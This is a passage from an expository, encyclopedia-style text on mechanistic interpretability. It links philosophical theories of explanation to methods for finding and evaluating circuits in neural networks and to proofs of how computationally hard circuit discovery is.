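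The philosopher Elliott Sober disagrees, arguing that low-level detail never makes an explanation worse and that the worst charge against it is that it "explains too much". The encyclopedia's answer uses his own example, lung cancer. Smoke contains many carcinogens, and any one of them explains only some of the cases that smoking causes, so doctors who want to prevent the disease target smoking. Similarly, the activity of exactly 0.1 in each of the 24 neurons explains the verb after "keys" but not the verb after "geese", which produces a different pattern. This is a good reason not to replace the coarse explanation with the detailed one, but a weaker reason not to give both. Sober may be right that adding the detail does no harm, at least when the reader can cope with the length.

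### How Strevens removes details

In *Depth* (2008), Strevens offers a procedure for deciding what an explanation can leave out. A breaking window is subject to an enormous number of physical influences, including those that determine the shape of every shard. Most affect how the window breaks but not whether it does. To explain why it broke at all, Strevens keeps only the difference-makers. He finds them by asking how little a scientist can say about the causes while it still follows that the window broke.

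The procedure starts from a full causal model, a set of true statements from which the outcome follows, with the deduction going from causes to effects. To explain the verb, these statements could give every weight in the network and the activity of every component when it processes "The keys to the cabinet". Strictly, Strevens would begin at a lower level, with the physics of the computer chip, but he lets scientists take such things for granted as a "framework".

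Next, the researcher deletes whatever the deduction doesn't need, including everything about G and some of the neurons. Any 11 neurons at 0.1 add up to 1.1, and no neuron can subtract from the total, so "are" follows whatever the other 13 are doing.

The researcher then replaces each remaining precise statement with a weaker one, as long as "are" still follows. For example, "These 11 neurons are each at 0.1" becomes "the neurons that H reads add up to more than 1".

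Blurring has to stop somewhere, because "the neurons add up to more than 1, or a faulty program changed the verb afterwards" is weaker still and also leads to "are". Strevens stops when further blurring would make the model no longer cohesive. In a cohesive model, the different ways a statement could be true are neighbours from the point of view of physics. He would not explain a broken window by saying that either a rock or a sonic boom hit it, since those physical processes are too unlike each other. The statement that the neurons add up to more than 1 seems cohesive, because a researcher could change any pattern of activity that fits it into any other by small steps, without the total ever dropping to 1.

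If the researcher had only deleted things, the result would have been the smallest set of neurons that is enough for the behaviour, which is what circuit researchers often look for. But the 24 neurons contain almost 2.5 million sets of 11, and any of them would work equally well. Blurring replaces all these sets with a single statement of what they have in common. Although this statement covers all 24 neurons, it names none of them and contains less information than any list of 11.

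Strevens's kind of minimality therefore leads to coarse explanations and doesn't justify a search for the fewest neurons. Looking for a coarse explanation and looking for the fewest neurons would have led to the same result only if a single neuron had carried the whole signal. Strevens also holds that a false assumption does no harm if it concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome, which gives researchers a way to judge their idealisations. Pretending that G is at zero is harmless by this standard, and even informative, because the reader learns from it that G doesn't matter to the verb.

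Critics find the rule about cohesion vague, and neural networks provide some evidence for this criticism. Suppose the model has another component, M, which adds 2 to the same total whenever the text matches a memorised phrase. In one case H supplies 2.4 and M supplies nothing, and in another H supplies 0.4 and M supplies 2. These cases are near each other numerically, since a researcher could move gradually from one to the other while keeping the total at 2.4. But the processes involved, following a rule of grammar and recalling a phrase, may be as different as a rock and a sonic boom. The researcher has to decide what "near" means before applying Strevens's rule.

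Potochnik objects that scientists do not follow the rule. Ecologists use one pair of equations for the rise and fall of predators and their prey, whether these are lions and zebras or spiders and flies. Strevens can accept such explanations if they take the details of each species as a framework, but he has to regard them as shallow on their own. Potochnik replies that the ecologists who use them seem satisfied. The encyclopedia partly supports Strevens here, because when very different systems follow the same pattern, one naturally wants to know why.

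### Why unlike systems behave alike

Batterman and Rice take up that puzzle in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). Magnets and fluids are made of different things, yet they behave in much the same way near their critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Physicists explain this by using a technique called renormalisation to show that most microscopic details don't affect the behaviour. Only a few features matter, including the number of dimensions and the symmetries of the system. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation has to show why all the differences between such systems are irrelevant, not just list what the systems have in common.

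Suppose engineers train ten language models from different random starting weights, and all ten choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. In some models a single head does this, and in others several heads share the task. A minimal-model explanation would have to show why these differences don't matter, perhaps by proving that training of this kind always produces some route that carries the subject's number to the verb. That would be a deep result, but an engineer couldn't use it to find which head to change in a particular model.

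Such explanations only partly fit Strevens's procedure. They discard whatever makes no difference, as he recommends, but they then cover systems that seem physically very different from one another. He has suggested treating those varied physical details as a framework. Batterman and several others go further and hold that these explanations are no longer causal.

### Causes in proportion to their effects

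Woodward's interventionist theory does not need to start from fundamental physics. On his view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, where an intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C. An explanation is deeper the more we can learn from it about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's theory of gravity explains the fall more deeply because we can also use it to work out how the speed would change if the Earth were heavier or the body much farther away.

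Covering more cases does not make an explanation deeper in this sense. Adding Galileo's law to Boyle's law gives a statement that applies to more things, but teaches nothing new about what the pressure of a gas depends on. Similarly, Woodward says that an explanation of a neural circuit in one kind of animal does not improve if the circuit turns up in other animals. So finding heads like H in other language models would not deepen the explanation of H. Machamer and colleagues also distinguish the amount of detail from scope. "DNA makes RNA makes protein" holds for nearly all life, while "RNA makes protein" holds only for some viruses, but the two are equally abstract.

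Woodward also wants causes to be proportional to their effects. The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon called Sophie, who pecks at red things and nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks at it. "She pecked because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson one, so "because it was red" is better. If she had learned to peck only at scarlet things, "because it was scarlet" would be the better answer. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward describes the aim as capturing the full range of dependence relevant to the effect.

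As an explanation of the verb, "H was at 2.4" is too specific, like "scarlet". It is true, but it suggests that 2.1 might have produced something else. "H was active" is too broad, because H is also slightly active for "key". "H was above 1" is proportional, and it is very close to the explanation that Strevens's procedure produced.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory cannot deliver this result because it puts no effective limits on the variables an explanation may use. Suppose we describe the target with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan (a greenish blue). Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the cause matches the effect perfectly, and we have no reason to prefer "red". Similarly, a researcher could explain the verb with a variable whose only values are 2.4 and 0.2. Franklin-Hall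 also sees the opposite danger, that the theory will lead us to prefer explanations so abstract that they are almost empty. For example, "The model was in one of the states that make it write 'are'" is perfectly proportional to the verb but doesn't help anyone.

Requiring a variable's values to cover every case that could arise solves only part of the problem. Scarlet and cyan leave out crimson, and 2.4 and 0.2 leave out 2.1 and 2.7, so "above 1" is again better than the pair of exact numbers. But the requirement does not rule out the empty explanation, since a model is always either in a state that makes it write "are" or not in one. A researcher could also still list every possible value of every neuron, which would answer more questions about what would have happened than "above 1" does. Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake both make this point. If a better explanation is just one that answers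 more such questions, the best explanation of the verb would be the entire network.

Some of Woodward's defenders answer that moderately abstract explanations are the best at identifying changes that would have altered the outcome. This seems right, and it gives a reason to reject the empty explanation, which nobody can use to change the verb without already knowing what produces "are". But this defence relies on what people want to do with an explanation, since the facts about what depends on what don't determine the right level of abstraction by themselves.

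### A level for each use

Williams and colleagues, who doubt that a network has a single correct division, accept this conclusion for interpretability. In their view, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step or explain it by describing the channels in the membrane. Similarly, one researcher may say that H moves a total while another asks how H finds the subject of the sentence, and both are studying mechanisms. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their view does not let a researcher include any detail they like, because G remains irrelevant to the verb on any of these divisions.

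They also recommend studying how a model behaves in unusual cases, since its mistakes can suggest how it works inside. Suppose the invented model outputs "The news are" because "news" gives a total of 1.3. The coarse explanation predicts this mistake from the total, which is enough for someone who only wants to know when the model will go wrong. A developer who wants to correct the mistake has to look at the separate neurons. If three of them respond to any word that ends in "s" and contribute 0.1 each, silencing those three lowers the total for "news" to 1.0, so the model outputs "is". The total for "keys" falls only to 2.1, so the model still outputs "are".

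## Finding a circuit and testing whether it is minimal

The developer who corrected "The news are" already knew which neurons to silence. In a real model, someone first has to find the components and then check whether the proposed circuit includes unnecessary ones.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) carried out the best-known early search for a circuit. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million weights and 144 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary".

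A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. To ablate a head, they replaced its activity with its average activity over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name appears twice.

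They worked backwards from the output, patching one head at a time and letting the change travel only along the direct route to the parts they had already identified. Three heads, which they called name movers, copy a name to the output. Four others keep the name movers from attending to "John", and several earlier heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Two more heads lower the lead. Overall, the heads find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

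Wang and colleagues then switched off all three name movers at once. The lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit, which brought it to 26 heads.

Knowing the procedure helped the researchers predict a mistake. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating Mary as well as John should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra mention was of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

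The mechanism includes more than the 26 heads. GPT-2 small also has layers of ordinary neurons between its layers of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left these running throughout. The model can't do the task if all of the neuron layers except the first are switched off.

### Three criteria and their scores

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. Let F(C) be the average lead of the right name when they ablate every head outside the circuit C, and let F(M) be the average lead in the whole model. C ∖ K is the circuit C without the heads in the set K.

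- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M ∖ K) − F(C ∖ K)| is small for every set K of heads in C.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

On faithfulness, the circuit fell short of the model by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the lead.

The completeness criterion is meant to catch missing backups. A circuit that includes the name movers but not their backups can match the model until someone switches off the name movers. Then the circuit stops working, but the model still works. A full test would cover every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Switching off random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. But when they built sets head by head to make the difference as large as possible,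 it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit therefore failed their hardest test, and they could not interpret most of the sets that exposed the failure.

The minimality formula includes the set K because a backup head does almost nothing until the name movers are turned off. With a suitable K for each head, every head changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size, though some barely reached that threshold.

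They also tried a simpler circuit with 13 of the same heads and no backups. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, but even random knockouts showed that it was incomplete. The 13 heads may be a good enough explanation for someone who wants to know how the model normally picks a name, but not for someone who wants to disable the behaviour.

### Automated searches

Finding a circuit in this way takes a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the kind of component and a threshold. ACDC starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input. For each connection in turn, it replaces the value with the one from a contrasting input and measures how much further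 the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the extra movement is below the threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in their circuit.

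ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. On two small artificial models, it did badly when it replaced the activations passing through removed connections with values from contrasting inputs, but it recovered the known circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one experiment, the order in which it tested the connections changed the result. Its threshold also applies to each removal separately, so many small losses can add up to a large one.

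ACDC runs the model once for every connection, which is slow. A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The estimates can be poor because patching is usually a large change. A variant called EAP-IG improves them by averaging the gradients at several points between the two inputs, according to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026).

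*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for comparing methods for finding circuits. One measure gives higher scores to circuits that perform the task well, and another lowers the score for any difference from the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on this benchmark. Averaging the scores of several methods did best on the performance measure. An entry that discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples did especially well on the other measure.

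The two measures can disagree because a circuit may outperform the model it comes from. For example, if a researcher leaves out the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's lead, the remaining heads can produce a larger lead than the whole model does. Such a circuit performs the task well but misrepresents how the model behaves.

Backups also distort the results of methods that score components separately. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary patching scores the backup name movers at 0.74 and the name movers at only 0.14, because the backups hide the damage when the name movers fail. When the researchers also held some of the later heads at their normal values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

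The JuntaLearner method patches sets of heads together. It scores each head and draws sets in which high-scoring heads are more likely to appear. It then adjusts the scores to favour the sets that damage the behaviour most when patched. The sets start large and shrink during training, and the result is a ranking of all the heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with other methods on 15 model-task pairs, using scores that give extra weight to small circuits. MAttr, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), is one of the main alternatives to it.

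| Method | Disabling the behaviour | Preserving the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Patching every head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 |

JuntaLearner's main advantage over separate patching is its speed on large models. On Llama 3.1 8B it took at most 16 minutes, while separate patching took 97. On the MIB benchmark, MAttr recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits, but these often outperformed the model. On the measure that penalises outperforming the model, JuntaLearner's circuits scored a total of 9.1 out of 12 and MAttr's scored 1.0. The best method in late 2026 therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to preserve, match or disable a behaviour.

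A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit belongs to a single behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a search on an equal mixture of the name task and a sequence-completion task. The resulting circuit in GPT-2 had a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks, although the circuit found using only the sequence task had negative faithfulness on the name task.

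### Circuits that fool the criteria

Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, invented tiny networks for which the three formulas give strange results. In one, node A does the task perfectly by itself. A second node always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the network adds all three outputs. The constants cancel, so the whole network scores 1. If only one constant is present, the sum is wrong and the score is 0.

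Removing a node can make an incomplete circuit complete. The circuit that consists of A and +1 scores 0 while the network scores 1, so it is incomplete even with no nodes knocked out. If a researcher removes +1, the remaining circuit, A alone, is complete. It matches the network's score of 1, and when A is knocked out of both, both score 0.

The circuit that contains all three nodes is faithful and complete because it is the whole network. It also passes the minimality test, since removing any one node lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the circuit containing only A also passes all three tests. The minimality formula tests each node separately, so it doesn't show that the two constants can be removed together.

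The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If the two constants count as one node, removing that node changes nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the same circuit minimal again.

In another of their networks, node A does half of the task and node B1 does the other half. B1 normally keeps a backup, B2, inactive, but B2 can do B1's half if B1 is removed. The circuit of A and B1 is faithful but incomplete, because removing B1 breaks the circuit but not the network. Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include every backup.

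### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give more precise definitions in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguishing four grades of minimality. All four depend on a faithfulness test that a circuit either passes or fails. The weakest grade comes from Adolfi and colleagues.

Their example uses the operation "exclusive or", written ⊕. It gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1, and 0 otherwise, so two equal values cancel. The network has six parts and two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1.

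| Part | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x2 | x1 | x1 | x1 ⊕ x2 | x1 ⊕ x2 | 0 |

The network combines all six parts with exclusive or. Parts v2 and v3 cancel, v4 and v5 cancel, and v6 adds nothing, so the output is x2. A circuit is faithful if its parts combine to x2 for all four possible inputs. Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 16 are faithful.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | How many of the 16 qualify |
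|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | All six parts | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v1 | 1 |

The full set is quasi-minimal because removing v1 changes the output. It isn't locally minimal, since v6 can go without any effect. (Hadad and colleagues use the set v1 to v5 as their quasi-minimal example, but that set is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks it.)

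The circuit v1, v2, v3 gives x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1, which is x2. Removing v1 leaves 0, and removing either v2 or v3 leaves x1 ⊕ x2, so the circuit is locally minimal. But removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which still gives x2, so the circuit isn't subset-minimal.

The circuit made of v2 and v4 gives x1 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x2, which is again x2. Neither part gives x2 by itself, so neither can be removed and the circuit is subset-minimal. It still has twice as many parts as v1, the only cardinally minimal circuit, and the two circuits have no parts in common.

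By these definitions, the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small is not subset-minimal. If a gap of 0.46 counts as faithful, then the 13-head circuit is faithful too, and the larger circuit contains it.

### Three ways to search

Hadad and colleagues compare three search algorithms by the number of times each has to test whether a circuit is faithful.

The greedy algorithm goes through the parts once and removes each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. ACDC works in much the same way. Suppose the greedy algorithm starts with v6 and goes backwards through the exclusive-or network. It removes v6. Removing v5 as well would leave a circuit that computes x1, so it keeps v5. The same happens with v4, and removing v3, v2 or v1 also breaks the circuit. After six tests, the algorithm ends with v1 to v5.

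The exhaustive algorithm repeats these passes until one removes nothing, because a part that was necessary may become unnecessary once others are removed. This guarantees a locally minimal circuit. In the example, a second pass takes five more tests and removes nothing, so this algorithm also ends with five parts even though one would be enough.

The binary-search algorithm removes parts in blocks. It removes the first half of the list and tests whether the remaining circuit is still faithful. If so, the algorithm removes half of the remaining parts, and if not, it puts back half of what it removed. It stops when it has a faithful circuit that would no longer be faithful without the next part on the list. With the same order as before, it removes v6, v5 and v4 together, and the remaining three-part circuit is faithful. Removing v3 as well makes the circuit unfaithful, so the algorithm stops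 at v1, v2 and v3.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Tests for n parts | Tests for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Ends at a quasi-minimal circuit | About log₂ n | 10 |
| Greedy | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 1,000 |
| Exhaustive | Ends at a locally minimal circuit | Up to about n²/2 | About 500,000 |

The binary search found a smaller circuit here than the exhaustive search did, and it used 2 tests instead of 11, although its guarantee is weaker. It found the smaller circuit because it removed v4 and v5 together. If it had started with v1, it would have kept all six parts.

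Searches that remove one part at a time get stuck whenever parts cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many networks, none of the three algorithms finds a subset-minimal circuit.

### When adding parts never does harm

The greedy algorithm works better if adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if it has this property. The test in the exclusive-or example isn't monotonic, because v1 alone is faithful but adding v2 makes it unfaithful.

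With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, some part would be in the final circuit but not in the smaller one. When the algorithm tried removing that part, the remaining parts would have included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have been faithful, and the algorithm would have removed the part.

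Researchers can make the test monotonic by making it stricter. They require the circuit to match the network whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, within the range that inputs from some region can produce. This region has to include every input in the circuit's scope. Adding a part to the circuit then leaves one fewer part free to vary, so it can't make the match worse.

The proof also has a condition that is harder to meet. If some parts can take certain values on one input and other parts can take certain values on another, some single input must produce all these values together. Even the invented spam filter doesn't meet this condition. Neuron A is 2 on some messages and neuron B is 0 on others, but no message produces both, because A is 2 only if the message has a link and B is 0 only if it doesn't.

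Monotonicity also lets researchers search for the smallest circuit without trying every subset. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of parts whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. In the network with a backup, A is a blocking set by itself, and B1 and B2 together are another. A faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set. The smallest collection of parts that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit, here A with either B1 or B2.

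Conversely, the smallest collection that shares a part with every faithful circuit is the smallest blocking set, which here is A alone. Disabling a behaviour requires a blocking set, so engineers can use the same theory for that as well as for finding circuits.

Their algorithm looks for blocking sets with one part, then two, then three. As it finds them, it keeps computing the smallest collection of parts that includes at least one from each set found so far. If this collection is faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists. If it isn't, any faithful circuit must still have at least as many parts. The number of candidate sets grows very quickly, and computing the smallest collection is NP-complete, although modern solvers can often do it.

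### Circuits with a proof of faithfulness

Most circuit researchers test faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that proves limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They gave a network and its circuit the same image, then used the verifier to check that the two outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other for every change to the pixels up to a small limit. For comparison, they ran the same greedy algorithm but tested only three images at a time.

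They did this for four small image networks. In three of them, the components are filters that each detect a pattern anywhere in an image. The sizes and times are averages over at least 100 circuits.

| Network's task | Components | Size from sampling | Certified size | Time from sampling | Certified time | Sampled circuits that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s | 80.8% |
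| Animals and vehicles | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s | 72.4% |
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 90.5% |

The percentages exclude the few cases where the verifier ran out of time. Certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding them took thousands of times longer.

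A circuit fails here if some small change to the image could push its score for the right digit more than 2 logits away from the network's, so a circuit can fail even if it recognises the right digit. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the winning digit keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 27% of the sampled circuits failed. These circuits were also smaller, averaging 5.2 neurons. Much of the failure rate therefore depends on how exact a match the researcher asks for.

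The scope matters just as much, because a minimal circuit for a wide enough scope can be nearly the whole network. When the limit on pixel changes for the digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, every sampled circuit failed, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For the runway network, certified circuits had an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters after the limit rose from 0.005 to 0.01.

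A separate experiment kept the images fixed and varied the parts outside the circuit. Between 37% and 67% of the circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their average failed when the parts could take other realistic values. Certified circuits were not always larger, since for the digits they averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for circuits found by setting outside parts to zero.

Hadad and colleagues also compared three of the search methods on 50 images of digits, using a test that varied both the image and the parts outside the circuit. The binary search was the fastest but kept larger circuits than the greedy algorithm did. The method based on blocking sets was the slowest, needing thousands of proofs for each image even when the sets were limited to three neurons. In some runs, the size of the greedy circuit equaled the lower limit, so no smaller circuit was possible.

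None of these networks has more than 72 components. The greedy search on the digit network took about 18 seconds per neuron. At that rate, one pass over the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small would take nearly a week. Each proof would also be much harder, because verifiers still work poorly on transformers, the type of network that language models use.

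## How hard it is to find the smallest faithful circuit

Faster verifiers would shorten each test but would not reduce the number of circuits a researcher may have to test. Better access to the network would not help either. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that finding a circuit that is enough to produce a behaviour would still be hard even with a complete map of the brain and no difficulty recording from it or intervening in it. Neuroscientists often assume that incomplete maps and these practical difficulties are what keep them from finding circuits.

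Their networks were abstract, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves similar results for a type of network that people train.

### The problem, stated exactly

Adolfi and colleagues study multi-layer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds only the next layer and the final output is 0 or 1. A circuit consists of the network's input and output neurons, some of its other neurons, and all the connections between them. The researcher removes the remaining neurons, which amounts to setting them to zero.

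Their central problem is called "bounded local sufficient circuit". Given a network M, an input x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of neurons in M, the task is to find a circuit C with at most u neurons for which C(x) = M(x), or to show that none exists. Anyone who could do this quickly could also find the smallest circuit, by lowering u until no such circuit existed.

This version is local, because the circuit has to match the network only on x. In the global version, it has to match on every possible input.

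### A puzzle about friends

The local version is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. To check one, a researcher counts the circuit's neurons and runs it once on x.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing how to turn another hard problem into it. That other problem is to decide, given a list of who is friends with whom, whether there is a group of k people who are all friends with one another. No fast general method for this is known or expected.

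Suppose there are five people, and k is 3. Ana, Ben and Cal are all friends with one another, Cal is also friends with Dee, and Dee is friends with Eli. That makes five friendships. The proof turns them into a network of 12 neurons in four layers:

1. One input neuron passes on the input, which is 1.
2. Five person neurons copy it.
3. Five friendship neurons each become active only if both friends' neurons are active.
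4. The output neuron gives 1 if at least three friendship neurons are active, since three mutual friends have three friendships.

The whole network outputs 1, and we want to know whether some circuit with at most eight neurons does too. Such a circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three friendship neurons, which leaves room for three person neurons. Three people can have three friendships only if they are all friends with one another. Ana, Ben and Cal are, so the circuit exists. If Ana and Cal were not friends, any three of the remaining friendships would involve at least four people, and no circuit that small would output 1.

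The same construction works for any number of people and any k, so a fast way to find small circuits would also be a fast way to find groups of mutual friends. With five people, it is easy to check the possible groups by hand, but 1,000 people can form about 10⁸⁵ different groups of 50.

### When the circuit must work on every input

In the global version, the circuit must match the network on every possible input, so even checking a proposed circuit is hard. A network with 100 binary input variables has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. The researcher has to search for a circuit and, for each candidate, search for an input on which it differs from the network.

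Problems of this form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p"). The task is to decide whether one side has a choice that works whatever the other side does next, like a chess player looking for a move to which the opponent has no good reply. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class are harder than anything in NP, the family of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in the class.

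### Other questions about the same network

Researchers also ask which neurons they would have to remove or patch to change the output, and Adolfi and colleagues studied these questions too. The table includes the answers for the friendship network when the input is 1. For patching, the network receives 0 and the patched values come from a run on 1.

| Query | What the researcher wants | Friendship network | One input | Every possible input |
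|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u neurons that reproduce the output alone | 8 neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Necessary circuit | At most u neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | Cal | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the network's output | Cal | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching | At most u neurons that give the network another input's output when patched | Any three friendship neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
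| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any u neurons from a given set | Yes, for any one of Ana, Ben, Dee and Eli | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |

The robustness query is in coNP, which is NP with the yes and no answers swapped, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no. Π₂ᵖ is Σ₂ᵖ with the answers swapped in the same way.

Hadad and colleagues call a necessary circuit a blocking set. (The proof doesn't count the input and output neurons, since every circuit contains them.) Without Cal's neuron, only two friendships can become active, so no circuit that lacks it can output 1.

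Ablation is a weaker requirement. In the exclusive-or network from the previous section, removing v1 changes the output, but the circuit made of v2 and v4 can still reproduce the original output. Both queries are NP-hard, so a researcher who only wants to disable a behaviour with as few changes as possible isn't guaranteed an easier search.

A computer can answer the robustness query for one input if the given set is small, because it can try removing every combination of neurons. A set of 20 neurons has about a million combinations.

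### Shallow networks, small circuits and near misses

These problems are hard even in shallow, simple networks. The friendship network has only two layers between its input and its output, and every nonzero weight is 1. The proof works for any number of people.

Some NP-hard problems are manageable even for large inputs, because the effort grows explosively only with a quantity that stays small. Adolfi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that finding small circuits in big networks is not one of them, even if the network's depth is also small. If it were, and finding a circuit of u neurons took, for example, 2ᵘ steps multiplied by the size of the network, finding 10 neurons among a million would take about a billion steps. Trying every set of 10 would take about 10⁵³.

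Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. They rule out any fast method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, or within whatever percentage a researcher chooses. A fast method with a looser guarantee remains possible, such as one that always finds a circuit at most three times the smallest size. For necessary circuits, they also rule out any fast method that guarantees a circuit within a fixed multiple of the smallest size.

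They also rule out fast methods that are right with high probability, and fast methods that fail on only a small number of cases of each size. These results need further assumptions, which most complexity theorists accept. If those assumptions are true, there are more than a few hard networks, though they could still be a tiny share of all networks.

It is also hard to count the small circuits in a network. A researcher might want to know the number because a crude search is more likely to find a small circuit if there are many. But a fast way to count them would also be a fast way to solve every problem in NP and in Σ₂ᵖ, so it is hard to find out in advance whether a crude search is likely to succeed.

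### Explaining a decision by its inputs

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) had already used complexity theory to study explanations in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, but they looked at which parts of an input explain a decision rather than which parts of the network do. They imagine a journal that lets a machine reject papers. One explanation for a rejection is the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, such as deleting two formulas. Another is a "sufficient reason", a set of facts that guarantees rejection whatever else the paper contains, such as having more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.

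"Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity" proposes that one type of model is more interpretable than another if its explanations are easier to compute. One such explanation is the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of input features whose values guarantee the model's output. For a single neuron, it is easy to find by ranking the inputs by their contributions. Finding it is NP-complete for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multi-layer perceptrons. This fits the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret, but the ranking of the simpler models depends on the question. For example, counting how many inputs with certain features the model accepts is easier for decision trees than for single neurons.

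Barceló and colleagues also found that depth can matter. Finding the smallest change to an input is already NP-hard for networks with few layers, and under an assumption about finer grades of difficulty, it is harder with 36 layers than with 6. This is compatible with a later proof by Adolfi and colleagues that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single layer between input and output.

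### What can be found quickly

Some questions about a network's parts are easy to answer. A researcher can find the neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one list and weakly to every picture in another by running the network on both lists and checking each neuron's responses.

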